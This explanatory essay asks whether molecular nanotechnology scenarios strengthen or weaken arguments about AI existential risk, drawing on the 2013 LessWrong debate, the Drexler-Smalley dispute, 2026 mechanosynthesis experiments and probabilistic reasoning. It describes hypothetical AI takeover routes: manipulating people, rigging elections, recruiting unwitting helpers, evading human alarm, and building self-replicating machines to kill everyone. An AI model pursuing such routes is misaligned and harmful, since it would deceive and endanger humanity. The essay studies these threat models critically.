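# Speculative technologies and religious comparisons in arguments about AI risk: when they persuade and when they backfire

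## What is the dispute about?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most people who worry about it have in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science and strategy. They argue that such a system could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that humans would fail to stop it because it would plan better than they could.

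People new to arguments about AI risk often ask how a computer program could kill anyone. They point out that it runs on a server, has no hands, and puts out text and signals, and that someone can presumably pull the plug. People who warn of the risk usually answer with an illustrative scenario, a specific story of how a catastrophe could happen, offered as an example and not as a forecast. Many of these stories depend on a speculative technology, meaning one that nobody has built and whose feasibility informed people dispute.

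The most common choice is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products by nanoscale machines that place atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field, associates the concept with *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, and with very small mobile "assemblers" that bond atoms together. The word "nanotechnology" also covers carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, among other things. Those two exist, but they don't provide a programmable way to manufacture large objects, so their existence settles little about Drexler's proposal. The physics of that proposal remains in dispute, most famously in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, where Drexler defended it against the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley.

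The dispute is about whether telling the nanotechnology story helps. Some people defend it as a teaching aid. Others think it makes the whole warning sound like science fiction to the listeners whose support would matter most.

### The 2013 discussion on LessWrong

Supporters of the two positions argued directly with each other in June 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On 22 June the user leplen asked, in the full title of the post *For FAI*, whether molecular nanotechnology is "putting our best foot forward". ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI", the forum's term for a superintelligence that is safe for humans.) The post drew more than a hundred comments.

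leplen was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, and he was no sceptic about AI. He granted that a smarter-than-human AI would be very hard to control and that the stakes for humanity were enormous. What bothered him was the company the argument kept. Writers on the forum would say that an AI "cracks protein folding" and goes on to build whatever it likes, with no account of the physics in between. To him, building such machines looked roughly like making chosen lego structures by shaking a large bin of lego while blindfolded. Perhaps a superintelligence could manage it. But to assert it without explanation, he thought, put a writer in the same class as "people on the internet who have their own ideas about physics".

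He also thought the example unnecessary, because an AI somewhat cleverer and more motivated than a typical human leader could take power by familiar means, such as manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing its enemies. One commenter called this view parochial, arguing that human minds specialize in handling other humans, so handling people looks easier to them than building machines, while an AI with a very different mind might find the reverse. leplen answered that humans control fairly large resources, and that getting access to those resources may be the easiest route to power for a "young" AI, whatever it wanted the power for. Another participant added that an AI would need human hands until it had its own.

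He said the nanotechnology talk made him nervous about sharing the literature with people he worked with. If he had encountered the chain of reasoning from smart computer to nanobots before he had read the Sequences (Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality) and built up some goodwill, he would have dismissed the whole movement as soft science fiction, and it would have been hard to persuade him to take a second look.

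leplen guessed that writers kept using nanotechnology to make the future sound more plausible through burdensome details. A burdensome detail is an added specific that makes a story feel more believable while making it less probable. The probability that an AI takes over and builds molecular nanotechnology on the way can never exceed the probability that an AI takes over. But leplen doubted that the added detail made the story more believable. He considered nanotechnology less likely than human-level AI, so for him it made the story less believable too.

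Several people rejected the guess about motive. One called it unreasonably accusatory and said that Yudkowsky and others brought up nanotechnology because they believed it was possible and that an AI would be likely to use it. Another said that people on the forum took nanotechnology for granted, along with cryonics and Dyson spheres. A third quoted John Cramer's claim that nanotechnology would reduce any manufacturing problem to "what is essentially a software problem", which I think explains the pairing with AI better than the other two replies. If that were so, a superhuman programmer would also be a superhuman manufacturer, and the question about hands would be resolved.

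Yudkowsky replied briefly that *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, contained "lots and lots of physics" and that people had already had this whole discussion. leplen answered that what was settled for Yudkowsky was not settled for his audience. A user called shminux then said that anyone who thinks the physics is harder than Drexler claims should address the book's arguments one by one. Another participant said leplen's own conduct should set off his crackpot alarm, since he had complained about missing physics, received a reference to the physics, and changed the subject to public relations.

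leplen admitted that he had not managed to get through the book in three days, and said he had no strong opinion on whether the technology was possible. He was confident only that it was controversial. It did not come up in materials science seminars and it won nobody any grants. To show why that mattered even if Drexler was right, he brought up the Hohenberg-Kohn theorems, which imply that one can determine the lowest energy of a system of atoms without knowing its wave function. Physicists had proved them some fifty years earlier. He still would not drop that statement on a reader without a citation, because the reader could not check it and might reasonably stop reading.

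Yudkowsky disliked the pattern of the exchange, in which someone says a claim has no support, hears of massive support, and then retreats to saying that the claim is bad publicity anyway. He would accept the retreat if the person first said "oops" to admit the mistake. Otherwise, he would treat leplen's reaction as an observation about leplen and not let it persuade him. The complaint has some force, since the post opens with the physics. But the post's title was about presentation all along, and a friendly materials scientist's reaction is the kind of evidence one needs on that question, though it is only one observation.

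Yudkowsky's side was less united than his reply suggests. A commenter who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology thought Drexler got the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build it went well beyond Drexler's. An earlier LessWrong post, *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, defended the modelling behind molecular gears but did not call belief in a nanofactory scientific until somebody builds one.

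### The example as a teaching aid

One defender in the *For FAI* thread made a different argument, which depended little on the physics. The commenter wrote that the goal is to convince people that carelessly designed machine intelligence is a problem. People resist because they think the machine is just a computer, will need humanity, and will therefore never kill everyone. The commenter argued that this reasoning would be wrong even if nanotechnology were impossible, but that nanotechnology is a powerful educational tool because it offers "an obvious intuitive path to the apocalypse".

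Someone replied that the argument works equally well with God or the Devil in place of nanotechnology. This is the substitution objection, which holds that an argument proves too much if it still works after such a swap. The defender answered that there are compelling reasons not to expect God to steer the future, whereas nanotechnology will more likely than not be a major factor in it.

The critic then asked why anyone would use an argument known to be bad when so many good ones were available. The defender replied that most of the good ones take longer to explain or provoke further objections from the same flawed intuitions, and that the aim was to save the world, not to feel smug. The critic answered that a speaker whose bad argument is refuted loses "whatever credibility you may have had".

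The defender thought this could not happen, because the worst an opponent can do is point out that nobody has shown nanotechnology to be possible. The speaker can then ask whether the opponent is prepared to bet the human species on its being impossible, and can add that its possibility doesn't matter anyway, because of some more sophisticated argument about "optimization power" (roughly, a system's ability to steer the world toward the outcomes it aims at). The defender left a placeholder for that argument. The defender concluded that the example, used this way, does no harm and helps with "the overwhelming majority of semi-literate audiences".

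That is too hasty in at least one respect, because another commenter had already described a refutation as a critique that names the page, states what Drexler proposes there, and shows why it won't work. A speaker can also lose a listener without being refuted. Elsewhere in the thread, a participant suggested that a superintelligence might program a spinning hard drive to write out working "femtotech", machinery at the scale of the atomic nucleus, within a millisecond. When challenged, the participant put the probability near zero but said that at least one of thousands of equally outlandish ideas would probably work. A sceptic compared this to a financial adviser who mentions at every meeting that the client might win the lottery. The client has good reason to find another adviser, even though nobody can prove this one wrong.

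### Four roles for a speculative technology

Much of the misunderstanding in the thread happens because a sentence like "the AI could build nanobots" can serve at least four purposes in an argument.

- As an illustration, the technology stands in for a whole class of means. One commenter had always read Yudkowsky this way: the AI will invent something powerful or find a new use for something that exists, and nanotechnology is one of a dozen candidates.
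- In a lower-bound argument, the speaker claims that a superintelligence could do at least this much, so its real methods would be as good or better. A commenter who took this to be the usual intent noted that it lightens the burden, because the speaker need only defend the possibility of nanotechnology or of something similarly powerful.
- A premise is a claim that the conclusion needs, so that the argument fails if the claim is false. Nobody in the thread defended nanotechnology as a premise. leplen's worry was that the case for friendly AI "assumes or appears to rely on" it, and to an outsider the appearance is enough.
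- A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. The person who makes one owes the listener evidence about likelihood, and a bare possibility will not do.

A speaker who means "nanotechnology or something like it" has a safer claim than one who means only nanotechnology, because P(N or M) is at least as large as P(N), where M is any other method as powerful as N. A speaker who forecasts a takeover by nanotechnology has the riskier claim, P(A and N).

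Speakers often switch between these roles without saying so. The commenter who defended the teaching aid began with an illustration that would work even if the technology were impossible. In response to the comparison with God and the Devil, the same commenter offered a forecast at better than even odds, then said a few replies later that the technology didn't matter. Each statement is defensible by itself, but a listener who hears all of them in one conversation might reasonably wonder which one the speaker would stand behind.

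### What counts as backfire

leplen's prediction was that the nanotechnology detail would "backfire" with anyone who did not already believe in it. Backfire here means the outcome in which using an example leaves an audience less persuaded, or less trusting of the speaker, than leaving it out would have. The comparison is with the same case minus the example. A listener who shrugs at the nanobots and carries on as before is a failure of the example, but not a case of backfire.

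Readers can also be persuaded that AI is dangerous without trusting the literature that argues for it. For example, leplen stayed convinced of the danger but lost his willingness to share the literature with his colleagues. An advocate would have trouble noticing that kind of damage, because the potential readers never receive the link.

The outcome also depends on the audience. leplen conceded that the example might attract people who already believed in molecular nanotechnology, and that this could be worth losing some computational materials scientists. A commenter who sympathised with the chemists reported that people with chemical expertise very often, though not always, find the idea preposterous. The defender had the opposite impression of lay audiences. Neither offered data, and leplen's account of how he would have reacted without the Sequences is a guess. The thread therefore gives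 good reason to think that the example can backfire, but almost no indication of how often it does.

A week later leplen posted the examination of the physics that he had promised during the argument. The exchange left other questions open too. If Drexler's machines cannot work, is the case for worrying about AI any weaker? Do concrete stories persuade people more than abstract arguments? When an expert refutes the example, how much credibility does the speaker lose? Does the comparison with God and the Devil expose a real flaw, or does it only make a warning sound silly? Would examples such as rigged elections and manipulated officials persuade the people whom nanobots put off? And if the nanobot example does persuade most audiences, may a speaker who doubts it use it anyway?

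## Where did the nanotechnology example come from, and does the science support it?

### From *Engines of Creation* to *AGI Ruin*

Drexler warned about nanotechnology and AI together before most of the literature on AI risk existed. He was a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when he published *Engines of Creation*, and in one chapter he warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened people and life on Earth. Baum (2003) recalled this warning in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, when he introduced the two men's letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*. In the book, Drexler also had great hopes for assemblers, which he said would build anything without pollution and open the solar system to settlement.

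*Nanosystems*, which grew out of Drexler's 1991 doctoral thesis at MIT, gave specific figures for the idea. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), written by a sympathetic reader who was planning his own experiments, lists the claims from the book's first chapter. A machine could position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a typical carbon bond. One device could perform more than a million operations a second. A factory of such devices could assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and a production system could double its own capital stock in the same time.

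Of these claims, self-replication matters most to Drexler's proposal. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that places one atom per operation, a million times a second, places 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so assembling a kilogram in that time would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Nobody could build that many one at a time. But if a single device could double its numbers every 10,000 seconds, about 52 doublings would be enough, and they would take six days. The proposal therefore needs both precise placement and self-replication, and evidence that machines can place atoms precisely is not evidence that they can copy themselves.

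By 2013 the story of an AI that cracks protein folding and goes on to build nanobots was familiar enough on LessWrong for leplen to complain about it. Its best-known version came later. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, explained that nanotechnology is the example he usually uses because people have analysed it in detail, and because the analysis yields what "definitely look like physically attainable lower bounds". In outline, the story has these steps:

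| Step | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence exists and has a motive to remove humans | Conjecture |
| It deals with people and businesses over the internet | Existing software can do this |
| It designs proteins that will perform a new function | Partly real: researchers modify proteins for new functions, but only simple ones |
| It obtains the proteins through suppliers and an unwitting helper | The suppliers exist |
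| The proteins form a crude first factory | Conjecture |
| The first factory builds stronger, non-biological machines | Conjecture |
| Those machines copy themselves from air and sunlight, spread, and kill everyone | Conjecture: only living things replicate this way today |

The third row has changed the most since the story first circulated. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a LessWrong essay, noted that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had shown protein folding to be far easier than anyone expected. That removes an old objection to the scenario. But predicting a protein's shape is a smaller task than designing proteins that work together as a programmable factory.

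The staged route in *AGI Ruin*, with soft machines first and hard ones later, follows Drexler. In his 2003 letters he suggested using self-assembly to build molecular machines in solution, using those to gain limited control over chemical synthesis, and then working up to better systems. But the example ends with replicators that live in the open air, which were not part of what he was proposing by then. He told Smalley that his nanofactories contained "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", only computers, conveyors and positioning devices on something like a desktop. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that he also said the concept did not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. Drexler's later proposals therefore argue for a very capable factory, and a further argument is needed to get from there to open-air replicators.

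### Fingers, glue and water

Chemists usually make molecules by putting reactive ingredients into a liquid or gas, where they collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot, so that position decides what reacts with what. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the physicist who writes as titotal (2023) explained the difficulty by comparing it to bricklaying. A bricklayer holds a brick by friction, which doesn't really exist between single atoms. The tool has to form a chemical bond with its cargo instead and break that bond at the right moment, like a bricklayer who has to glue a hand to the brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then tear the hand away.

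Smalley raised two objections in a 2001 *Scientific American* article. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. Manipulators are themselves made of atoms, and he thought that controlling a reaction would take more manipulators than could fit around it. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, that atoms would bond to the manipulator and not come off.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. The machine would position a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours and so don't need to be held individually. He pointed to enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins), which do precise chemistry without fingers.

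Smalley accepted the comparison but argued that it created a dilemma for Drexler. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water, and biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler's machine would share these limits if it also worked in water, and otherwise it would rely on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

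Drexler chose the dry option, which he called machine-phase chemistry. Conveyors and positioners bring the reactants together, and groups of atoms fixed next to the reaction site can reproduce some of the effects of a solvent. Holding a molecule in place also keeps it away from other molecules it could react with, which ought to prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that work reliably this way was anything but "a very, very short list".

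I find this last objection much stronger than the one about fingers, because experiments can address it. The finger argument has not held up well even among sceptics. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had written a detailed critique of Drexler's programme. Yet in an interview covered by IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Smalley had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" but had raised other important criticisms.

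### What experimenters have built

In 1990 IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials by sliding 35 xenon atoms across a cold metal surface with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that senses a surface through a tiny electric current. Sliding weakly held atoms is very different from building with strong chemical bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force alone to pick single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put them back. Rintamaki considers the paper reporting this arguably one of the most important in the field, and says an "experimental dark age" followed.

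The main effort during those years was the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. They wanted to build with diamond and similar materials because a machine with nanometre-sized parts has to be very stiff to keep them in position. The plan had four stages: basic diamond mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly of complex structures, many tools working in parallel, and finally a nanofactory that could build another nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three by 2023. In a version of the plan on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, the key early milestone was to place carbon on a diamond surface within five years, and the first phase was expected to cost about $5 million.

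When titotal looked into what had come of this, every publication on the collaboration's list seemed to be theoretical or computational. One representative paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but when the tool withdrew, the lowest-energy outcome was for it to pull the carbon back up. The simulated placement failed four times out of five with germanium atoms holding the pair, and every time with silicon. The tools could also ruin one another by fusing together or stripping hydrogen from each other's surfaces. In a later simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe but did not feel qualified to rule out.

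Moriarty's team was the only experimental one to join the project, which started in 2008. He told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced no more than a few poorly resolved images. When the microscope's tip loses its shape on silicon, the experimenter can often restore it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a separate metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The team moved to silicon, where it had much more success and built a mechanical switch a few atoms in size. titotal concluded that nobody had placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond and that the research was "fairly dead".

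That description is now out of date. Freitas and Merkle have co-written a series of papers from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat sample. In inverted mode, the moving part carries a flat silicon chip, and tall molecules stand upright on the surface below it. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the chip and can also add atoms to it or remove them.

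In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this arrangement to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They covered the chip with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a reactive gap, and lined the gap up with a molecule carrying a carbon pair. Then they switched off the voltage and pressed the two together, going 50 picometres deeper each time until something changed. The pair landed in the intended spot in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). Nine placements in a row formed an X of 18 carbon atoms.

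They also added a second carbon pair to the first, which made a chain of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, whose success rates ranged from 84% to 97%. Multiplying those rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom structure without a mistake. Moriarty had told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. Building on top of a previous placement is a small first step in that direction.

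In the companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report the sticky-fingers problem in laboratory tests of the same carbon-carrying tool on bare silicon. The bond between the tool and the carbon has a calculated strength of 5.213 electronvolts, almost the same as the 5.184 for the new bond between the carbon and the surface. The carbon transferred in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the other attempts, the carbon stayed on the tool, which also pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

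They then built a different tool, replacing the germanium atom that held the cargo with carbon and shortening the tool's legs. The stronger bond never released the carbon. This tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 63 at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C) and 100 at 77 kelvin. So stickiness is a real problem, but chemists can design around it, and in this case they used it to remove silicon atoms.

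There are several reasons for caution. Both papers are preprints, and all their authors work for the company. Identifying a structure depends largely on how well a microscope image matches a simulated one. The carbon went onto silicon rather than the diamond surface of the original milestone. Each tool molecule delivers its cargo once, after which the operator moves on to a fresh one made by ordinary chemistry, and the apparatus makes none of its own parts. Smalley's list of reliable reactions now has a few well-documented entries but is still short.

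### From eighteen atoms to a factory

Rintamaki lists five milestones toward Drexler's goal: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. The 2026 work falls somewhere between the first and second. Nobody has built a motor by mechanosynthesis. The assembler arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms. Rintamaki believes Drexler won the argument with Smalley, but says that even this design is not well understood.

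Errors make it harder than it looks to go from eighteen atoms to four million. If each placement succeeds with probability *p*, and nothing corrects mistakes, then *n* placements all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 93% per placement, nine in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row less than once in a thousand tries. To have even odds of building a four-million-atom arm without a mistake, one atom at a time, a machine would need an error rate of roughly one in six million placements. Real factories, however, inspect parts and fix or discard the bad ones. Blue and colleagues report a very early version of this, using a tool to pick up a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left behind. But inspection and repair take time and machinery, which any estimate of a nanofactory's speed has to account for.

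The closest thing to an official assessment of these questions is the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Congress had asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing technology, and the committee decided to examine Drexler-style manufacturing too. The report concluded that self-assembly, in which molecules fall into place without anyone positioning them, can already produce materials and simple devices, but cannot by itself produce very complex objects because it has no means of correcting errors.

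The committee granted that Drexler's technical arguments use accepted scientific knowledge. But it found the feasibility of his proposals hard to evaluate because experiments had demonstrated so few of the key ideas, and it warned that showing a structure would be stable does not explain how to build it. It concluded that the attainable error rates, speeds and energy efficiencies of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments to test the models.

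Both sides can quote this, but I think each would leave something out. The committee did not call the idea impossible or pseudoscientific. It placed Drexler in a tradition of visionary engineering, alongside Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which were later built, and modern studies of space elevators, which nobody has built yet. It also declined to endorse the numbers, and Yudkowsky's lower bound depends on numbers of that kind.

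The new experiments partly address the committee's complaint by demonstrating some of the basic chemical steps, but they provide little evidence about speed, energy use or replication. Drexler's supporters have been fairly open about how much work remains. Since 2001 the Nanofactory Collaboration has kept a public list of unsolved technical challenges, which includes points from Moriarty and the physicist Richard Jones. The Collaboration describes the list as "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete".

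### What living cells prove

Supporters of the nanotechnology example often appeal to biology. Living cells are full of molecular machines and copy themselves from simple ingredients, so self-replicating nanoscale machinery is possible. Some bacteria can double their numbers in about twenty minutes when food is plentiful, which is faster than the doubling time in *Nanosystems*.

This proof may not extend to the machines Drexler has in mind. Cells build with a limited range of materials, in water, using soft parts that thermal motion shakes constantly. Jones argued in his book *Soft Machines* that machinery at that scale ought to work this way, exploiting random motion and self-assembly. Drexler instead wants rigid parts that go where the design puts them. One commenter on titotal's post explained that stiffness is what would let a machine work predictably, atom by atom. Without it, parts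 drift about, each step succeeds only with some probability, and the system needs many repair and recycling mechanisms. Such a system would look a lot like a cell, and it is not obvious that it would outperform one.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* tries to get around this limit. The essay, whose author admits to knowing little physics, argues that Drexler's being wrong would matter only if existing biology were close to optimal in every important respect, which seems unlikely because evolution has left so many materials and designs untried. I agree that this is unlikely, but the argument proves less than intended, because there may be a great deal of room to improve on bacteria without any of it leading to a rigid, general-purpose factory. A commenter on the essay raised a similar worry about a related proposal for large engineered organisms that would do industrial work under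 an AI's control. The commenter said that animals do grow and multiply quickly, but that the proposal requires much more than animals have ever been shown to do.

### Could a superintelligence skip the laboratory?

titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of progress, a Drexler-style nanofactory was at least sixty years away, if one was ever built. An obvious objection is that the scenario involves a superintelligence, which would make progress faster.

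titotal's answer begins with the limits of calculation. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for systems of this size, so physicists approximate, and good simulations can still take days or weeks on a supercomputing cluster. Machine learning speeds up some of these calculations. It does not remove the need to check them, and the diamond project shows why. Two simulations of the germanium tool gave opposite answers about whether it would work, and the problem that actually stopped the experimenters, repairing a worn tip, was not in the simulations at all. The 2026 work offers a similar lesson. Blue and colleagues write that the two competing bonds were so close in strength, and their model so limited, that it was difficult to predict the outcome. They found out by running the experiment a couple of hundred times.

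titotal argues that an AI that needs experiments to develop nanotechnology would be slowed down by its need for a laboratory. If it relied on human technicians, it would work at human speed. To do without them, it would first have to get humans to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. It could not speed up the construction with nanotechnology, because it would need the laboratory to develop nanotechnology. titotal limited most of this analysis to the next decade or so and assumed no sudden explosion in AI capability. Some details are also out of date, such as titotal's report in 2023 that AI helped mainly with coding and grant applications.

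The commenter with the strongest reply accepted nearly all of the chemistry. They agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce a nanofactory in our lifetimes, but said the important question is whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. They gave about an 80% chance that a diamond-like, self-copying nanofactory is possible in principle, and 95% if it can be made of any material. As a "wild guess", they gave 50% to some very powerful nanofactory appearing and only 5% to its being diamond-like. They argued that nobody knows how much insight, computation and experiment the problem requires, so an estimate should span many orders of magnitude, and a million superintelligences might cover many of them.

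titotal agreed, at better than 95%, that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, though with no idea how much more impressive. For the diamond-like version the figure was somewhere between 0 and 10%. What titotal rejected was the setting. A million superintelligences might not exist, might not cooperate, and would have trouble running a huge research programme without some human raising the alarm. The other commenter replied that the work need not be secret, that human workers could simply follow instructions, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year.

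Both said they were guessing, and their guesses about chemistry are closer than their argument suggests. They disagree about how many superintelligences there will be, whether they would control people and equipment, and how quickly they could run experiments. More progress in mechanosynthesis won't settle the first two questions, but it could help with the third, because each new result shows how much trial and error a step took. So far it seems to take quite a lot, even for a company with dozens of researchers working on carbon and silicon.

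### What the evidence settles

Everyone in this dispute accepts that cells contain self-replicating molecular machinery and that self-assembly can make useful materials. It is also now hard to deny that mechanical force can put chosen atoms in chosen places and form strong bonds. That counts against Smalley's finger argument, at least as a claim that such chemistry cannot work at all.

The early timetables have failed as well. In 1999 Yudkowsky reported that Drexler's ballpark figure for molecular nanotechnology, as of 1995, was 2015, and that his own guess was no later than 2010. Freitas and Merkle expected parallel assembly by 2023. Three years after that date, the best published result from their colleagues is a pattern of 18 atoms. These failures don't show that the technology is impossible, but they are a good reason to distrust new predictions of when it will arrive.

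No one has yet demonstrated anything from the motor onwards, including the rigid assembler, the factory that copies itself, and the machine that does so outdoors. Yudkowsky's phrase "physically attainable lower bounds" makes that easy to forget, though I know of no accepted proof that any of these is impossible. A calculation from accepted physics can show that a finished machine would run. For the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, an AI would also have to find a way to build that machine, starting from proteins, before anyone stopped it. Drexler's calculations offer a possible route, but experimenters have barely begun to follow it.

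## If the technology is impossible, does the argument fall?

If a chemist proved that nobody could ever build Drexler's machines, the damage to the case for worrying about AI would depend on the role nanotechnology played in that case. One can assess the damage without knowing how any audience would react to the proof.

### One inequality with two uses

leplen's complaint in *For FAI* about burdensome details rests on the rule that P(A and N) ≤ P(A), where A is "an AI takes over" and N is "it builds molecular nanotechnology on the way". Nobody disputes this, but it establishes less than it may seem to. It makes the nanobot story a riskier forecast, and leaves the bare claim that AI takes over as likely as it was before the story. A doctor who warns that smoking shortens lives, and then describes one patient's lung cancer in detail, has not made the warning any less probable.

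Defenders of the example can use the same inequality to set a lower bound on the probability of AI takeover. Anyone who gives the nanotechnology story a 15% chance has to give takeover at least 15%. If the technology is impossible, the lower bound drops to zero, which is compatible with any probability of takeover and so doesn't show that takeover won't happen.

Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument also works only if the technology is feasible. If it isn't, the speaker has to claim instead that "this or something as powerful" is possible. To refute that, a critic would have to rule out every equally powerful method, which no chemist can do.

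The fallback is less informative because it is a broader claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, the commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* who imagined a million superintelligences at work, raised his probability from 5% to 50% when he dropped the burdensome detail that a nanofactory be diamond-like. titotal was almost certain that something more impressive than bacteria is possible, but a machine slightly better than a bacterium would fit that description without threatening anyone. The lower-bound argument needs evidence that there is a substitute strong enough to defeat humanity. An unnamed replacement lacks the detailed analysis that led Yudkowsky to choose nanotechnology.

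In the discussion of titotal's post, one commenter wrote that highly engineered bacteria could do the job without any diamond, but that it would be dangerous to explain which kind. Someone replied that he knew a way to stop any engineered bacteria before they did harm, and that he wasn't going to explain that either. Readers have only the speaker's word for each claim, though keeping such details private may well be responsible.

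### How much one failed example should count

Another commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* objected to the switch from diamond to bacteria. In the commenter's analogy, Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows her that the boilers are fine, she answers that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter said that Alice could still be right, but her listeners should trust her prediction somewhat less than before.

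The reply was that Alice's theory had always been sabotage, and the boilers were one possible answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. A third participant said that learning the boilers were safe would not measurably change their 56.4% estimate that the ship would sink. The first commenter argued that if Alice's side had offered its ten clearest ways to sink the ship and all ten had failed, that would surely count for something, so one failure should count too, though less.

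Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how both could be nearly right. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a listener is 80% confident that a superintelligence could find some way to defeat humanity. If it could, suppose an outsider's guess at the method has a 10% chance of being workable. If it couldn't, no guess will work. After one failed guess, the listener's confidence should be

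(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.78.

That is a two-point drop, which few people could notice in their own opinions. After ten failures, it should be 0.58 if the guesses are independent.

The result depends heavily on the 10%. Kokotajlo argued for a low figure when he called the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess "very little evidence". He said that someone in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air aircraft without being able to say how people would build them. This is a good defense of a speaker who presented nanotechnology as a guess. But if the speaker had convinced the listener that nanotechnology would almost certainly work if anything would, the 10% becomes 90%, and its failure should cut the listener's confidence from 80% to 29%. A speaker who says that the lower bounds "definitely look" attainable cannot treat the example as an amateur's first try after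 it fails.

### A necessary step and five routes

The effect of a refutation also depends on how the argument uses the technology. Take two cases, again with invented numbers.

In the first case, catastrophe cannot happen without nanotechnology. If there is a 0.3 chance that nanotechnology is feasible, and a 0.5 chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Proof that nanotechnology is impossible would reduce this to zero. Weaker evidence has a proportionate effect, so an expert who persuades the listener to lower the chance of feasibility from 0.3 to 0.1 also cuts the listener's estimate of the risk by two thirds, to 0.05.

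In the second case, nanotechnology is one of five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.2 chance of succeeding. Each route fails with probability 0.8, so all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Adding the five probabilities would wrongly give 100%, because it counts a world once for every route that succeeds in it. If the chemist then proves nanotechnology impossible, which was enough to defeat the first argument, four routes remain and the probability of catastrophe falls by eight percentage points, to 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59.

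People who write about AI risk call the first kind of model conjunctive and the second disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models the risk from power-seeking AI as several conditions that must all hold for disaster to happen, while Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, models it as several conditions of which any one would be enough. The entry describes both models as simplifications, since a disaster might result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

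Kaj Sotala has done the most to develop the disjunctive view. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) answered critics who said that AI risk requires a long chain of events, in which an AI escapes, grows powerful enough to take over, and does it all too fast for anyone to notice. He replied that there are several pathways, and that people who want to control AI have to deal with them all. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) agreed with critics that the standard takeover story has "lots of burdensome details", and he addressed the problem by describing many stories.

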